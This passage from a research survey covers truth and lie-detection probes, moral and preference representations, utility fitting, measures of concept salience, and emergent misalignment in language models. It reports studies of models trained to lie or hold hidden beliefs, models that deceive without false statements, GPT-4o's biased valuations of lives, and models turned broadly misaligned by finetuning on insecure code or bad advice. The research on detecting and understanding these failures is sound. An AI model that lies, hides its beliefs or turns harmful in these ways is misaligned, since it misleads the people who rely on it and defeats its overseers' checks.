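Lies are easier to detect in larger models, though not in the hardest cases. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors, two of them activation probes, on 31 open models ranging from 2 billion to a trillion parameters. When a prompt led the model to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. Cooney also trained 13 models to have hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said, and verified those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Both activation probes and a detector based on the model's output probabilities did much worse on these models. Only a judge that read the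 written reasoning still did well. It reached 82% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers), but it had an advantage because Cooney had verified the beliefs from the same kind of text.

Asking a model whether a statement is true is also a stronger alternative to probing than it was in 2023, when it was nearly useless with OPT. Anthropic reports that asking models to classify their own statements as truthful or not scored 0.82 (guessing scores 0.5), even though some of the models had been finetuned to lie. The best detection technique Anthropic tried, which also worked by asking a model, scored 0.88.

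Even a perfect truth probe wouldn't detect every form of dishonesty. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) found that some open models can reliably deceive people without saying anything false. Similarly, if an estate agent says that the last inspection found no termites but omits that it was twenty years ago, the statement is true, and a truth probe should classify it as true.

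### When a representation counts as a belief

A probe could be accurate about the world and still misdescribe the model. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but he doesn't believe them and buys shares according to his own bad ones. Similarly, a probe can turn a model's activations into correct answers that play no part in what the model does.

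Harding's account requires that the system use the information a representation carries and that the representation be capable of being wrong. If a model mistakenly treats Sydney as the capital of Australia, its representation of truth should mark "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true. A probe that always matched the facts, even where the model was mistaken, would not be measuring the model's beliefs.

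Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four criteria for counting a model's internal representation as a belief, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2025). Roughly, the representation should track truth where the model is in a position to know it (accuracy), and the model's behaviour should depend on the representation (use). The representation should also be logically consistent, so that the model doesn't represent both a statement and its negation as true (coherence), and it should work the same way across subjects (uniformity).

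Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four criteria. Large models did well on accuracy but only moderately on coherence, and steering reliably changed their behaviour. Probes trained on diverse data found directions that were consistent across domains, which is more encouraging than the results on answers to different tasks. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) adds behavioural evidence that larger models more often give consistent answers when researchers ask about the same belief in several ways.

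Weak-to-strong generalization requires something close to uniformity, meaning that the model represents correctness in a similar way across different kinds of task, whether or not that representation counts as a belief. If a model represents "correct biology answer" and "secure program" separately, with nothing in common, then labels for biology answers can't pick out a concept that also works for programs. The supervisor would need usable labels for every kind of task, including those people judge worst.

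### Statements people cannot check

Suppose a truth probe trained on statements about cities and Spanish words gives an unproved mathematical conjecture a score of 0.9. The model may have worked out that the conjecture is true. It may instead represent that most mathematicians expect it to be true, or the sentence may just resemble those in textbooks. The probe would also produce a score if the model had no information about the conjecture, because a probe with two categories assigns every statement to one of them. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) criticises the assumptions behind existing probes and proposes one with more than two categories.

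Researchers can rule out some of these explanations. To test whether a probe tracks popular belief, they can train it on ordinary facts and try it on common misconceptions, where popular belief is false. Marks and Tegmark used a similar method to test whether probes track probable text. But this method can't rule out that a probe tracks "true, and people can verify it", because that matches truth on every statement people can label correctly.

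In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny one-layer model on data in which true statements tended to appear alongside other true statements, and false alongside false. The model first memorised individual facts. Much later it developed a linear separation between true and false statements, which helped it predict what came next. They found signs of the same pattern in ordinary pretrained models. If large models mostly learn about truth in this way, their concept of truth should be most reliable on subjects where the training text already separates truth from error. There's less reason to expect it to work on questions that no writer could answer, unless the model can infer the answer from other things it has learned.

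Researchers could test a probe by treating some known answers as if they were unknown. They could train it on easy statements and try it on expert-level ones, using the experts' labels only to grade it. If accuracy fell sharply, researchers should not trust the probe on the conjecture. If accuracy held up, that would be evidence that the concept extends beyond the easy cases, but the conjecture would be even further from those cases and would have no label to check the probe against. Mathematicians might still be able to compute some consequences of the conjecture. If the probe scored the conjecture as true and one of its consequences as false, at least one of the scores would have to be wrong.

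## Representations of morality and preference in language models

Developers want models to recognise whether a decision is fair or a request is harmful, but the labels they can collect are people's opinions. A proof may settle a mathematical conjecture, which is true or false whatever mathematicians think of it. It's harder to say what would settle a question about fairness or harm.

Suppose a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the protocol would mean hours more agony. A model could represent three things about this case. Judged value is how people would judge the nurse, for example that 70% would approve. Actual value is whether the nurse did the right thing. Model-held value is what the model tends to favour, such as the advice it would give a nurse in this position. A model might predict that most people would approve and still advise nurses to follow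 the protocol.

Weak labels on moral questions record how good the labelers judged something to be. The hope is that training a strong model on these labels elicits its concept of how good the thing actually is, or at least of how good people would judge it to be if they fully understood the case. So it matters whether a probe has found a representation of the labelers' judgments, of actual value, or of what fully informed people would judge.

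### Early work on moral directions

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duty, virtue, utility and everyday moral judgement. Language models of the time did poorly on it even after finetuning, though the paper called the results promising. The paper offered the dataset as a way to "measure, but not load" ethical knowledge. A model that scores high on ETHICS can predict the judgements in the dataset but may not act on them.

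*Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021) reported that BERT, an early language model from Google, had a "moral direction" in its representations that reflected society's norms about what to do and what not to do. *Representation Engineering* (2023) applied a similar approach to many concepts, including honesty, utility, harmlessness and aversion to power. For instance, scenarios with high utility produced different patterns of activations from scenarios with low utility.

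### Moral foundations

Several recent studies build on Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that people's moral judgements draw on distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in later versions, liberty. This psychological theory describes how people judge, so probes based on it also concern what people judge to be good or bad.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied seven base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and the finetuned version of each. They wrote or collected about 200 short scenarios for each of five moral foundations, and a similar number about breaches of social convention. As with truth probes, they found a direction for each foundation by subtracting one average from another. They tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation.

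In all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, the direction separated the posts it should have, but often only slightly. The distance between the two groups of scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations in each model's best layer, so the groups overlapped heavily. Reddit posts are messy, and some of the weakness may come from the labels. Still, the separation is much weaker than that of Bürger and colleagues' truth probe, which reached 94% accuracy on new topics.

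The steering results were stronger. Yu and colleagues added each direction to the activations while a model filled in a questionnaire about moral concerns. In 68 of 70 combinations, the model's score for the corresponding moral foundation rose steadily with the amount they added and fell when they subtracted it. Steering also shifted answers about political ideology, in line with the link psychologists have found between conservatism and concern for loyalty, authority and sanctity. Steering may have these effects by changing the kind of person the model answers as, and therefore whose judgements it predicts.

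The base models had these directions before any finetuning, as the representation claim requires. Finetuning then changed them inconsistently. For example, it made the care foundation more distinct in Llama 3.1 8B but all five foundations less distinct in Qwen2.5 7B.

### One moral direction or several

If a language model represented morality as a single concept, probes for different moral foundations, such as care and loyalty, should all point in the same direction. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tests this in three open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. It trains six probes, one per foundation, to tell moral sentences from neutral ones on the same topic, and compares the probes' directions by cosine similarity.

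In the smallest model, the average similarity between two foundations was 0.26. For six non-moral concepts, such as tense and sentiment, it was 0.013. A simple way to read the first figure is to imagine that each direction $u_i$ combines a part $s$ common to all six with a part $e_i$ of its own, where all these parts have length 1 and are at right angles to one another:

$$u_i = \sqrt{c}\,s + \sqrt{1-c}\,e_i, \qquad u_i \cdot u_j = c \quad (i \neq j)$$

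With $c = 0.26$, about a quarter of each direction (measured by squared length) is common to all the foundations, and the rest is specific to one. The common part may reflect emotion rather than morality, since moral sentences also tend to be emotionally charged. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that he didn't run the comparison that would separate the two.

Yu and colleagues present the separate directions they found as support for the view that morality has several irreducible parts. But where they contrasted one foundation with the average of the others, the method itself pushes the directions apart. With groups of equal size, the five differences add up to zero, so they can't all point the same way. Reblitz-Richardson's comparison with neutral sentences avoids this problem, so it is better evidence that the foundations are partly distinct.

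His probes reached 100% accuracy in their best layers, but he tested each on only eight pairs of sentences. They also detect only whether a sentence involves a moral foundation such as authority, which is much easier than judging whether anyone in it acted rightly. The same limitation affects his work on dilemmas such as the nurse's case (care against authority). Only about 12% of a typical dilemma's direction came from the directions for its two foundations, compared with 4% for unrelated foundations. He concludes that the model represents the tension, not a settled verdict. However, he trained these probes to tell dilemmas from neutral sentences, so they wouldn't have detected a verdict even if the model had one.

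### Whose judgements

Training a probe for right and wrong requires labels, and people often disagree about them. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators chose the preferable action in 100 everyday dilemmas. Each pair of annotators agreed on 65–69% of cases. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was between 0.32 and 0.36. When the same annotators judged what would benefit the person in the dilemma, kappa was 0.92. "Good for this person" might therefore be a much easier concept to specify with weak labels than "right".

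The study settled disagreements by majority vote, a common practice that gives each case a single label. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) warns that majority labels can hide minority views, and treats disagreement about moral cases as meaningful rather than as annotator error. This complicates the basic account of weak-to-strong generalization, in which a wrong label is a mistake that the student should not copy. If a third of people would condemn the nurse, their labels aren't obviously mistakes.

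In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 open models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, and found that the models' moral judgements also differed substantially between languages. The models generally matched human judgements best in English, even when the human judgements came from a Chinese dataset or from people answering in their native languages. So a model may have a good concept of what Chinese speakers judge right and still apply it less well in Chinese than in English.

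Some of that variation may arise while a model writes out its reasoning. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) gave models dilemmas in English or Chinese and separately chose the language they had to reason in. The language of the reasoning accounted for about twice as much variation as the language of the dilemma.

Both of these studies examined models' answers, and there is little evidence about the underlying directions. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) lists the transfer of moral steering vectors between languages as a question for future work. More is known about truth directions, since Bürger and colleagues found that their truth probe worked on German translations.

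### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

Studying the values a model itself holds requires a different method, because the labels have to come from the model's own choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) borrowed one from economics in *Utility Engineering*. If someone's preferences are coherent, a utility function can represent them by giving each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers.

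Twenty-three models compared pairs of outcomes from a set of 500 short written descriptions, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, or Japan granting citizenship to a selection of AIs. For each pair, the models were asked which state of the world they would prefer and could answer only "A" or "B". Each question was usually asked ten times, and each pair was presented in both orders.

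Because a model's answers to the same question vary, they gave each outcome $x$ a range of utilities with mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$. To predict a choice between $x$ and $y$, they divided the difference between the means by the combined spread:

$$z = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

The model should choose $x$ with probability $\Phi(z)$, the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. Suppose a fall in poverty has a mean utility of 1, a kayak has a mean of 0, and both variances are 0.5. Then $z$ is 1 and $\Phi(1)$ is about 0.84, so the model should choose the fall in poverty about 84% of the time. The researchers adjust the means and variances until the predicted probabilities fit the observed choices as closely as possible, then test the predictions on choices left out of the fitting.

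The fit improved with model size. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$, and $z$ to $x$. Coin flips would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, while the largest models produced them in less than 1%. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

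Mazeika and colleagues looked for these utilities inside the models by training linear probes on the activations produced as a model read a single outcome. The probes predicted the mean and variance of that outcome's utility. In larger models, the probes' utilities predicted choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to those choices. The activations therefore contain information about whether the model will prefer an outcome to others, even before it sees any alternative.

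Some of the utilities were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied an exchange rate of roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, though its answer to a direct question may be that it values no country's people above another's. Hardly anyone would defend that rate, so if the utilities are real, they are evidence that the values a model holds can differ from what people judge to be valuable.

### Whether the fitted utilities mean anything

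The models' choices may depend on how researchers ask. Mazeika and colleagues found that when two outcomes were close in utility, some models kept answering "A" whichever outcome had that label. They interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the format doesn't allow it, and averaging over both orders did improve predictions of new choices. They also varied the wording, labels and language of the questions, and placed them among long software logs. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, each model's utilities stayed highly correlated across these variations.

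All of those variations kept the forced choice between two outcomes, and other ways of asking can give less coherent results. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to estimate what a person would pay for various items. If the person would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, they should be indifferent between the first item and the second plus $10. The models' estimates broke this kind of rule often enough that no single utility function could faithfully summarise them. The models were predicting a person's preferences, so this doesn't contradict the results on models' own choices, but it does show that a model can make coherent choices without giving coherent numerical estimates.

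Zhou and Ackerman (2026) pose a more serious challenge in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They fitted utilities for seven newer models over religions, animal species, countries and policies, and predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

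Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better work, because urging them to try hard produced the better entry 76.8% of the time. The stakes did have some effect, since entries written when winning would fund something plainly harmful won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no sponsor.

These results suggest that the fitted utilities mostly describe how a model answers questions about its preferences. The effect of harmful outcomes indicates that some broad values influence how a model does its work, but the finer ranking of countries and religions apparently doesn't. A model might also prefer an outcome but treat an imaginary sponsor as unlikely to fund it, though that wouldn't explain why harmful sponsorship made a difference.

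### A direction for what the model chooses

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) offered a model two tasks, such as a maths problem and a piece of fiction, and had it do the one it chose. They used these choices to fit utilities for 6,000 tasks, then trained linear probes to predict the utilities from the model's activations. On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and fitted utilities was 0.87 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.94 for Qwen 3.5 122B. The correlation remained above 0.8 on topics left out of training.

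In Gemma, adding the probe's direction to one task and subtracting it from the other moved the chance of choosing the first task between about 1% and about 99%, depending on the sign. The same kind of steering had no comparable effect in Qwen, even though the probe was more accurate there. Qwen may still represent its preferences, because the direction that best detects a concept may not be the one that best changes it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that the two directions differed in 59 of 60 cases for truthfulness and sentiment.

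Gilg and colleagues also instructed Gemma to play an evil character. Their probe scored harmful tasks below harmless ones under the default assistant, but above them under the evil character. The probe apparently detects what the current character favours, much as some truth probes detect what a character believes. A model's values may therefore depend on the character it is playing rather than being fixed in the network, and anyone who wants to elicit them has to specify the character. Probes also don't always transfer between characters, since one from Qwen's default assistant was useless on a version of Qwen finetuned to be a sadist.

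Gilg and colleagues trained the probe only on choices between tasks, but it also separated true statements from false ones, by 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and about 1.3 in Qwen. They cite Lu, Song and Wang (2025), who found a single axis in a 14-billion-parameter model that affects its answers about value, sentiment and truth. Perhaps these models have a broad representation of approval that covers both the statements they accept and the tasks they favour. If so, a strong model trained on weak labels could learn to predict the assistant's approval instead of learning the intended task, because the assistant would approve of many correct answers.

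Gilg and colleagues found several directions at right angles to one another that all tracked preferences, so the one they focus on is unlikely to be a model's full representation of preference, and they don't claim that it is special. They also cite a 2025 finding by Zhao and colleagues that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. This is a useful example of a model separating judged value, here the harmfulness it recognises, from model-held value, here whether it refuses.

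### Human preference and reward models

Human preference matters most directly to alignment in reward models. A reward model typically computes its score as a weighted sum of its final activations, so it represents predicted preference linearly by design. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) evaluates reward models by probing them for six separate dimensions of preference. But training on human comparisons could have created whatever such probes find, so the results don't show what a model represented before that training, which is what the representation claim is about.

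Evidence that language models represent human preferences internally is weak so far. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports that activations in the deeper layers of a language model correlate with human preference labels and with reward scores. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) tested how well the internal states of a 2.6-billion-parameter model, not trained as a reward model, could be used to predict preferences. A linear probe picked the reply that a person preferred in about 61% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, and a nonlinear classifier did so in about 65%. An earlier version of the paper claimed 84.5% and 95.2%, but Kirin withdrew those figures after measuring again.

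No probe could reach 100% on this task, because people disagree about which reply is better, and a larger model might well do better. Still, 61% is consistent with Burns and colleagues' disappointing results on reward modelling. If a probe trained on correct labels can barely find the concept, there is less reason to expect noisy labels to elicit it.

### Moral opinion and morality

There is reasonably good evidence that language models represent moral concerns and their own inclinations. In at least some models, steering changes both moral answers and choices. But no result on morality matches the best one on truth, in which probes trained on comparisons of numbers also worked on the meanings of Spanish words. To match it, researchers would need to train a probe for right and wrong on one kind of case, such as broken promises, and show that it works on a very different kind, such as medical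 decisions.

A probe trained on people's moral judgements may not have found a model's concept of morality. The concept "people would judge this right" fits the training labels at least as well as "this is right", and better where people are mistaken, so high accuracy can't show which concept the probe has found. Steering the model with the probe can't show this either, because the model might call an act right whenever its activations indicate that people would approve.

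A truth probe can be tested on common misconceptions. A similar test for a moral probe would need correctly labelled cases that most people get wrong, but the labels would themselves be someone's moral judgements. If a panel of philosophers supplied them, a successful probe might have found "what philosophers would say", which a model can also learn from its training text.

History doesn't provide a clean test either. If a probe trained on the moral opinions of 1800 classified practices that people accepted then and reject now as wrong, it could be predicting modern opinion, because the model's training data includes text from the two centuries since. Checks for consistency are more useful. If a probe's output for the value of a life changed with the person's nationality, it would conflict with a principle that most people accept. Passing such a check would be much weaker evidence than failing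 it, because a set of moral opinions can be consistent and still wrong.

Weak-to-strong generalization may not require the model to represent actual value, however. The intent claim requires only the verdicts people would endorse if they understood the case, and researchers can test part of that. Suppose one group judges the nurse after reading a single sentence, and another judges her after learning that she knew the painkiller was likely to cause a fatal reaction. Researchers could train a probe on the first group's judgements of many such cases, then give the model the full facts and see whether the probe's scores move towards the second group's judgements. Even if they did, the model might only be predicting what informed people say. The test would also cover only moral questions whose facts people can learn.

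## Salience: which concept is easiest to elicit

A model could represent both what people say about the nurse after reading one sentence and what they would say if they knew all the facts. Labels from people who have read only one sentence would usually fit both concepts. Training then tends to elicit whichever concept is easier for the model to use, and the salience claim is that this is the concept people intended.

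A concept is salient if it takes less training or prompting to make a model answer by that concept than by a rival. An intended concept that takes 20 examples to elicit is salient if its best rival takes 2,000, but not if the rival takes two. Burns and colleagues tried several rough measures of salience, and other researchers have since added more.

### Fit and ease

*Sometimes less is more* (2026), a study of what neural networks learn from noisy data, distinguishes two properties of a feature. Predictivity is the share of training examples on which the feature matches the label. Availability is how easily a model can extract the feature and use it. If the code reviewers label 80% of programs correctly, a true concept of security has a predictivity of 0.8, while the concept of "what the reviewers would say" has a predictivity of 1.

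*What shapes feature representations?* (2020) found that networks with several useful features available tended to rely on the one that was easiest to decode before any training, sometimes even when a harder feature predicted the labels better. For pretrained language models, Lovering and colleagues found in 2021 that a feature's influence on a model's decisions is predicted by how extractable it is after pretraining and how much evidence the finetuning data provide for it. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) builds on their result.

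The number of labels matters too, which is easiest to see if we treat learning as compression. Imagine a learner that looks for the shortest way to write down the labels. It pays $K$ bits to specify a concept, then pays again to correct the labels that the concept gets wrong. With $n$ labels, of which the concept gets a share $e$ wrong, the total is roughly

$$\text{cost} = K + n\,H(e), \qquad H(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

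Suppose the security concept takes only 20 bits to specify, because the model already has it, but doesn't match 20% of the labels. Encoding the corrections adds about 0.72 bits per label. A rival concept that reproduces every label, including the mistakes, takes 2,000 bits and needs no corrections. The security concept gives the shorter total description until there are about 2,700 labels, after which the rival does. More labels from the same reviewers could therefore favour imitating the reviewers.

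These numbers are invented, but real networks switch in a similar way. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) reports that trained networks changed which feature they relied on at the dataset sizes where a compression account predicts a change. The networks shifted gradually, whereas the ideal learner switches all at once. So a concept that is salient with a thousand labels can be displaced by another with a hundred thousand.

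### Measuring salience

Prompting is one way to test how easily a concept can be elicited from a model. On seven language tasks, Burns and colleagues compared finetuning on correct labels with two kinds of prompt, one containing only an instruction and one that added five correctly labelled examples. Both prompts worked poorly for most model sizes, but for the largest models, the five-example prompt was competitive with finetuning on many of the tasks. Accuracy fell when the weak supervisor labelled the five examples, but the largest models still did about as well as, or better than, models given ordinary finetuning on weak labels.

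Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, combined few-shot prompting with finetuning by training Llama 3 8B on questions that each came with two labelled examples in the prompt. For the same spending on labels, this raised accuracy by up to five percentage points, for instance from 70% to 75%. Accuracy depended heavily on the quality of the finetuning labels but very little on the quality of the labels in the prompt. Mallen and Belrose think the examples help by making the task more salient. That seems plausible, since even a wrongly answered science question indicates that the task is about science questions.

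They also found weak evidence that larger models need fewer labels. On a broad test of academic subjects, 1,024 good labels did not reliably elicit Llama 3 8B's knowledge, while 256 elicited most of Llama 3 70B's. GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy with ten labels, but OpenAI had already trained that model further after pretraining, which may have made the test especially easy.

Prompting can measure the relative salience of a rival concept only if researchers can describe the rival. They can ask a model whether a program uses a well-known library, but they can't ask about a rival that nobody has thought of or that has no name in any human language.

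Linear probes offer a measure of salience that doesn't depend on wording. Burns and colleagues trained probes on the strong model's final activations, using correct labels. The probes averaged 72% accuracy across a set of language tasks, compared with 82% for finetuning on correct labels. The concepts were therefore only partly available in linear form in the final activations, the only ones tested.

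Burns and colleagues then finetuned the model on weak labels before training the probe on correct ones, and the probe's accuracy rose to 78%, closing 60% of the gap between 72% and 82%. Although the weak labels contained many mistakes, training on them made the true answers easier to read from the activations. The probe was also noticeably more accurate than the finetuned student's own answers. Burns and colleagues suggest finetuning on weak labels to make the concept more linear, then looking for it with a simple probe, but their own probe needed correct labels to find it.

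This supports the representation claim, but it also shows that readability doesn't decide which concept a model answers by. After the student was trained on weak labels, the intended concept was easier to read from it, but its answers were still worse than the probe's. Burns and colleagues cite a similar finding by Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), whose models gave very biased answers after training on biased labels but kept strong linear representations of the intended concept. A rival concept may be just as readable, which is also how a label-free search for a model's knowledge can find a distracting feature instead.

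A probe's final accuracy also doesn't show how many examples the probe needed. Description-length probing accounts for this by training the probe on larger and larger portions of the data and adding up its errors along the way. *MultiContrievers* (2024) explains the method and applies it to search systems. A concept that a probe can find from 50 examples scores better than one that takes 5,000, even if both reach the same accuracy. Features that score well tend to be the ones models use as shortcuts.

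Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, apply the same bookkeeping to finetuning. They record the model's loss on each example just before the model trains on it, $\ell_i$, and subtract the finished model's average loss on new examples, $L_{\text{test}}$:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\ell_i - L_{\text{test}}\right)$$

The result, excess description length, estimates how many bits of useful information the model absorbed. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions has a loss of 1 bit per label. If the loss stays at 1 for ten labels and then drops to its final value of 0.2, the model has absorbed 10 × 0.8 = 8 bits. If the drop takes a thousand labels, the figure is 800 bits. *Bits That Count* reports that when finetuning brings out an ability the model already has, a few bits from a single example can often produce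 a large share of its best performance, while teaching a new ability takes many more bits.

Excess description length could be used to measure salience in bits. Researchers would train one copy of a model on labels that follow the intended concept and another on labels that follow a rival concept, then compare the excess description lengths. The two sets of labels would need the same answer format, because part of each total would come from learning that format, which Donoway and colleagues warn can look like learning the task.

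Another possible measure of salience is the size of the change needed to elicit a concept. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, out of a language model's billions, could recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a finetuned one. This shows how little training some tasks need, but the same test would have to be run on rival concepts to find out whether the intended one is easier to elicit.

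### Extra text and pretraining leakage

Training can change how salient a concept is in a model. Burns and colleagues increased salience in reward modelling by first finetuning the student to predict the text of the ChatGPT comparison data, without showing it which responses people preferred. They took the idea from an earlier result, in which training a language model on online reviews made sentiment prominent in its internal representations. The extra finetuning raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even when the strong ceiling model had received it too.

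Stopping the training at the best moment brought PGR to 30–40%, similar to the results on language and chess. However, Burns and colleagues used correct labels to pick that moment, so overseers couldn't use this method on a superhuman model. The gain from the extra text is more useful because the text needs no labels. Still, people or stronger models may have written some of the responses, and the student could have learned from them what a better response looks like.

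GPT-4's pretraining data may have included similar tasks with people's answers. This pretraining leakage is the same problem on a much larger scale. Burns and colleagues conjecture that it inflates prompting results more than finetuning results, because a prompt works best when it resembles text in the pretraining data. If so, the largest models' success when prompted with five examples is a particularly poor guide to how they would perform on superhuman tasks.

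Some experimental evidence suggests that exposure in pretraining makes a concept easier to elicit. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) pretrained small models on artificial tasks, varying how often the data showed an unwanted version of each task, then briefly finetuned them on the unwanted version of a single task in one domain. Earlier exposure had little effect on how far the unwanted behaviour spread when the task was easy, but when it was hard, more exposure raised the spread, relative to the effect on the trained task, from about 0.20 to about 0.37. Superhuman tasks would presumably be among the hard ones.

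Burns and colleagues' experiment with image classifiers avoids leakage. In it, AlexNet supervised DINO models. AlexNet correctly identified the main object in 56.6% of photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. Burns and colleagues froze two DINO networks, trained a linear classifier on top of each using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 photographs, and tested the classifiers on another 10,000.

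| Student | Accuracy with AlexNet's labels | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

For the stronger student, ViT-B/8, the classifier recovered 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points. The other student's PGR is higher only because its performance gap was much smaller.

The result is encouraging, but object categories are a favourable case. Dogs and teapots look different, and people chose ImageNet's photographs to illustrate its categories, so a network can be expected to separate the categories even without labels. A backdoor's author tries to make it look like ordinary code, and the vision experiment provides no evidence that a model would learn the category "contains a backdoor" as readily as "teapot".

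### A rival that wins on correct labels

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) showed in *Generalization Analogies* that training can elicit a rival concept instead of the intended one even without wrong labels, the main reason given so far to expect this. They trained reward models to judge which of two responses follows an instruction better, then tested them on instructions of a different kind. They built 69 of these pairs of training and test data.

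A reward model based on LLaMA-30B, trained only on Python programming instructions, chose the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time. A reader could easily take this as evidence that the model had learned a general concept of following instructions.

Clymer and colleagues then wrote test cases in which following the instruction differs from doing what a typical person would do. In one, the instruction is roughly to name an animal that barks without answering in capital letters, even though a reply in capitals would earn $100. A person might well take the money, but a language model has no use for it. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions still often preferred the reply in capitals. Clymer and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to favour responses that fit a persona common in internet text, partly because they tended to prefer the text to which the language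 model assigned the highest probability.

A wrong answer on such a test could also mean that the model doesn't understand the instruction. To separate the two explanations, Clymer and colleagues defined a measure called elicitation:

$$\text{elicitation} = \frac{S}{T}$$

Here $S$ is the model's accuracy on the new kind of instruction after training only on the old kind, and $T$ is its accuracy after training on up to 650 examples of the new kind, with any clues that give away the answer removed. If $T$ is 90% and $S$ is 45%, elicitation is 0.5, meaning the model reaches half the accuracy it could. They also measured how much of $S$ an untrained model would get just by choosing the more probable response. This is a sensible baseline because they were worried that the model might learn to favor probable text instead of the intended concept.

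On the 15 hardest pairs, methods that worked with the model's internal representations beat standard finetuning, but they did about as well as guessing, or worse, on six. These are old models, and a current one would surely handle the barking animal example, but the general problem doesn't depend on the model's age. In the training data, "follows the instruction" and "sounds like a helpful person on the internet" nearly always agreed, and the models learned the second concept because pretraining had made it familiar.

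### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues found a more surprising rival in 2025 when they finetuned chat models to write insecure code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the models then gave toxic and otherwise worrying answers to general questions unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational.

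The educational version of the experiment is the most informative because the model also learned to produce flawed code there, but for a legitimate reason, so the flaws alone can't explain the change. The training examples fit at least two concepts, "writes insecure code" and "is a harmful assistant", and the model often generalized to the second. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues) reports that experts surveyed before the original publication had found this effect highly unexpected. Human intuition about which concept is easiest for a model is evidently not very reliable.

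Other training data have the same effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) finetuned models on bad medical, financial or sports advice and tested them on 168 prompts outside those fields. Between 27% and 35% of their answers were misaligned, depending on the training data.

### Why the broad concept is easier to learn

Turner and Soligo, in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, asked why a model trained on bad medical advice doesn't learn only to give bad medical advice. After they finetuned a chat model on 6,000 examples, it gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions.

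Adding good advice on other subjects to the data was an attempt to prevent the spread, but the model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad advice. The general misalignment disappeared completely only when the bad advice was diluted to a twelfth of the data. At that point the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time, so it had learned neither the narrow concept nor the general one.

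A direct penalty for changing anything else worked. Turner and Soligo generated good and bad advice in other fields, modelled closely on the medical examples. During training, they penalised the KL divergence between the original and finetuned models on this text, a measure of how far their next-word probabilities differ. With a strong enough penalty, the model gave bad advice on up to 65% of medical questions and no misaligned answers to the general ones. With a weaker penalty, the model could seem to have learned only the narrow concept, but broad misalignment appeared when the researchers scaled up the changes from finetuning.

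The researchers made three pairs of solutions to the same training problem, each with one narrow solution and one general one. For each pair, they added a different number of parameters to the model, using a single steering vector, a very small adapter (a set of extra weights), or a larger adapter. Then they compared the narrow and general solutions in two ways.

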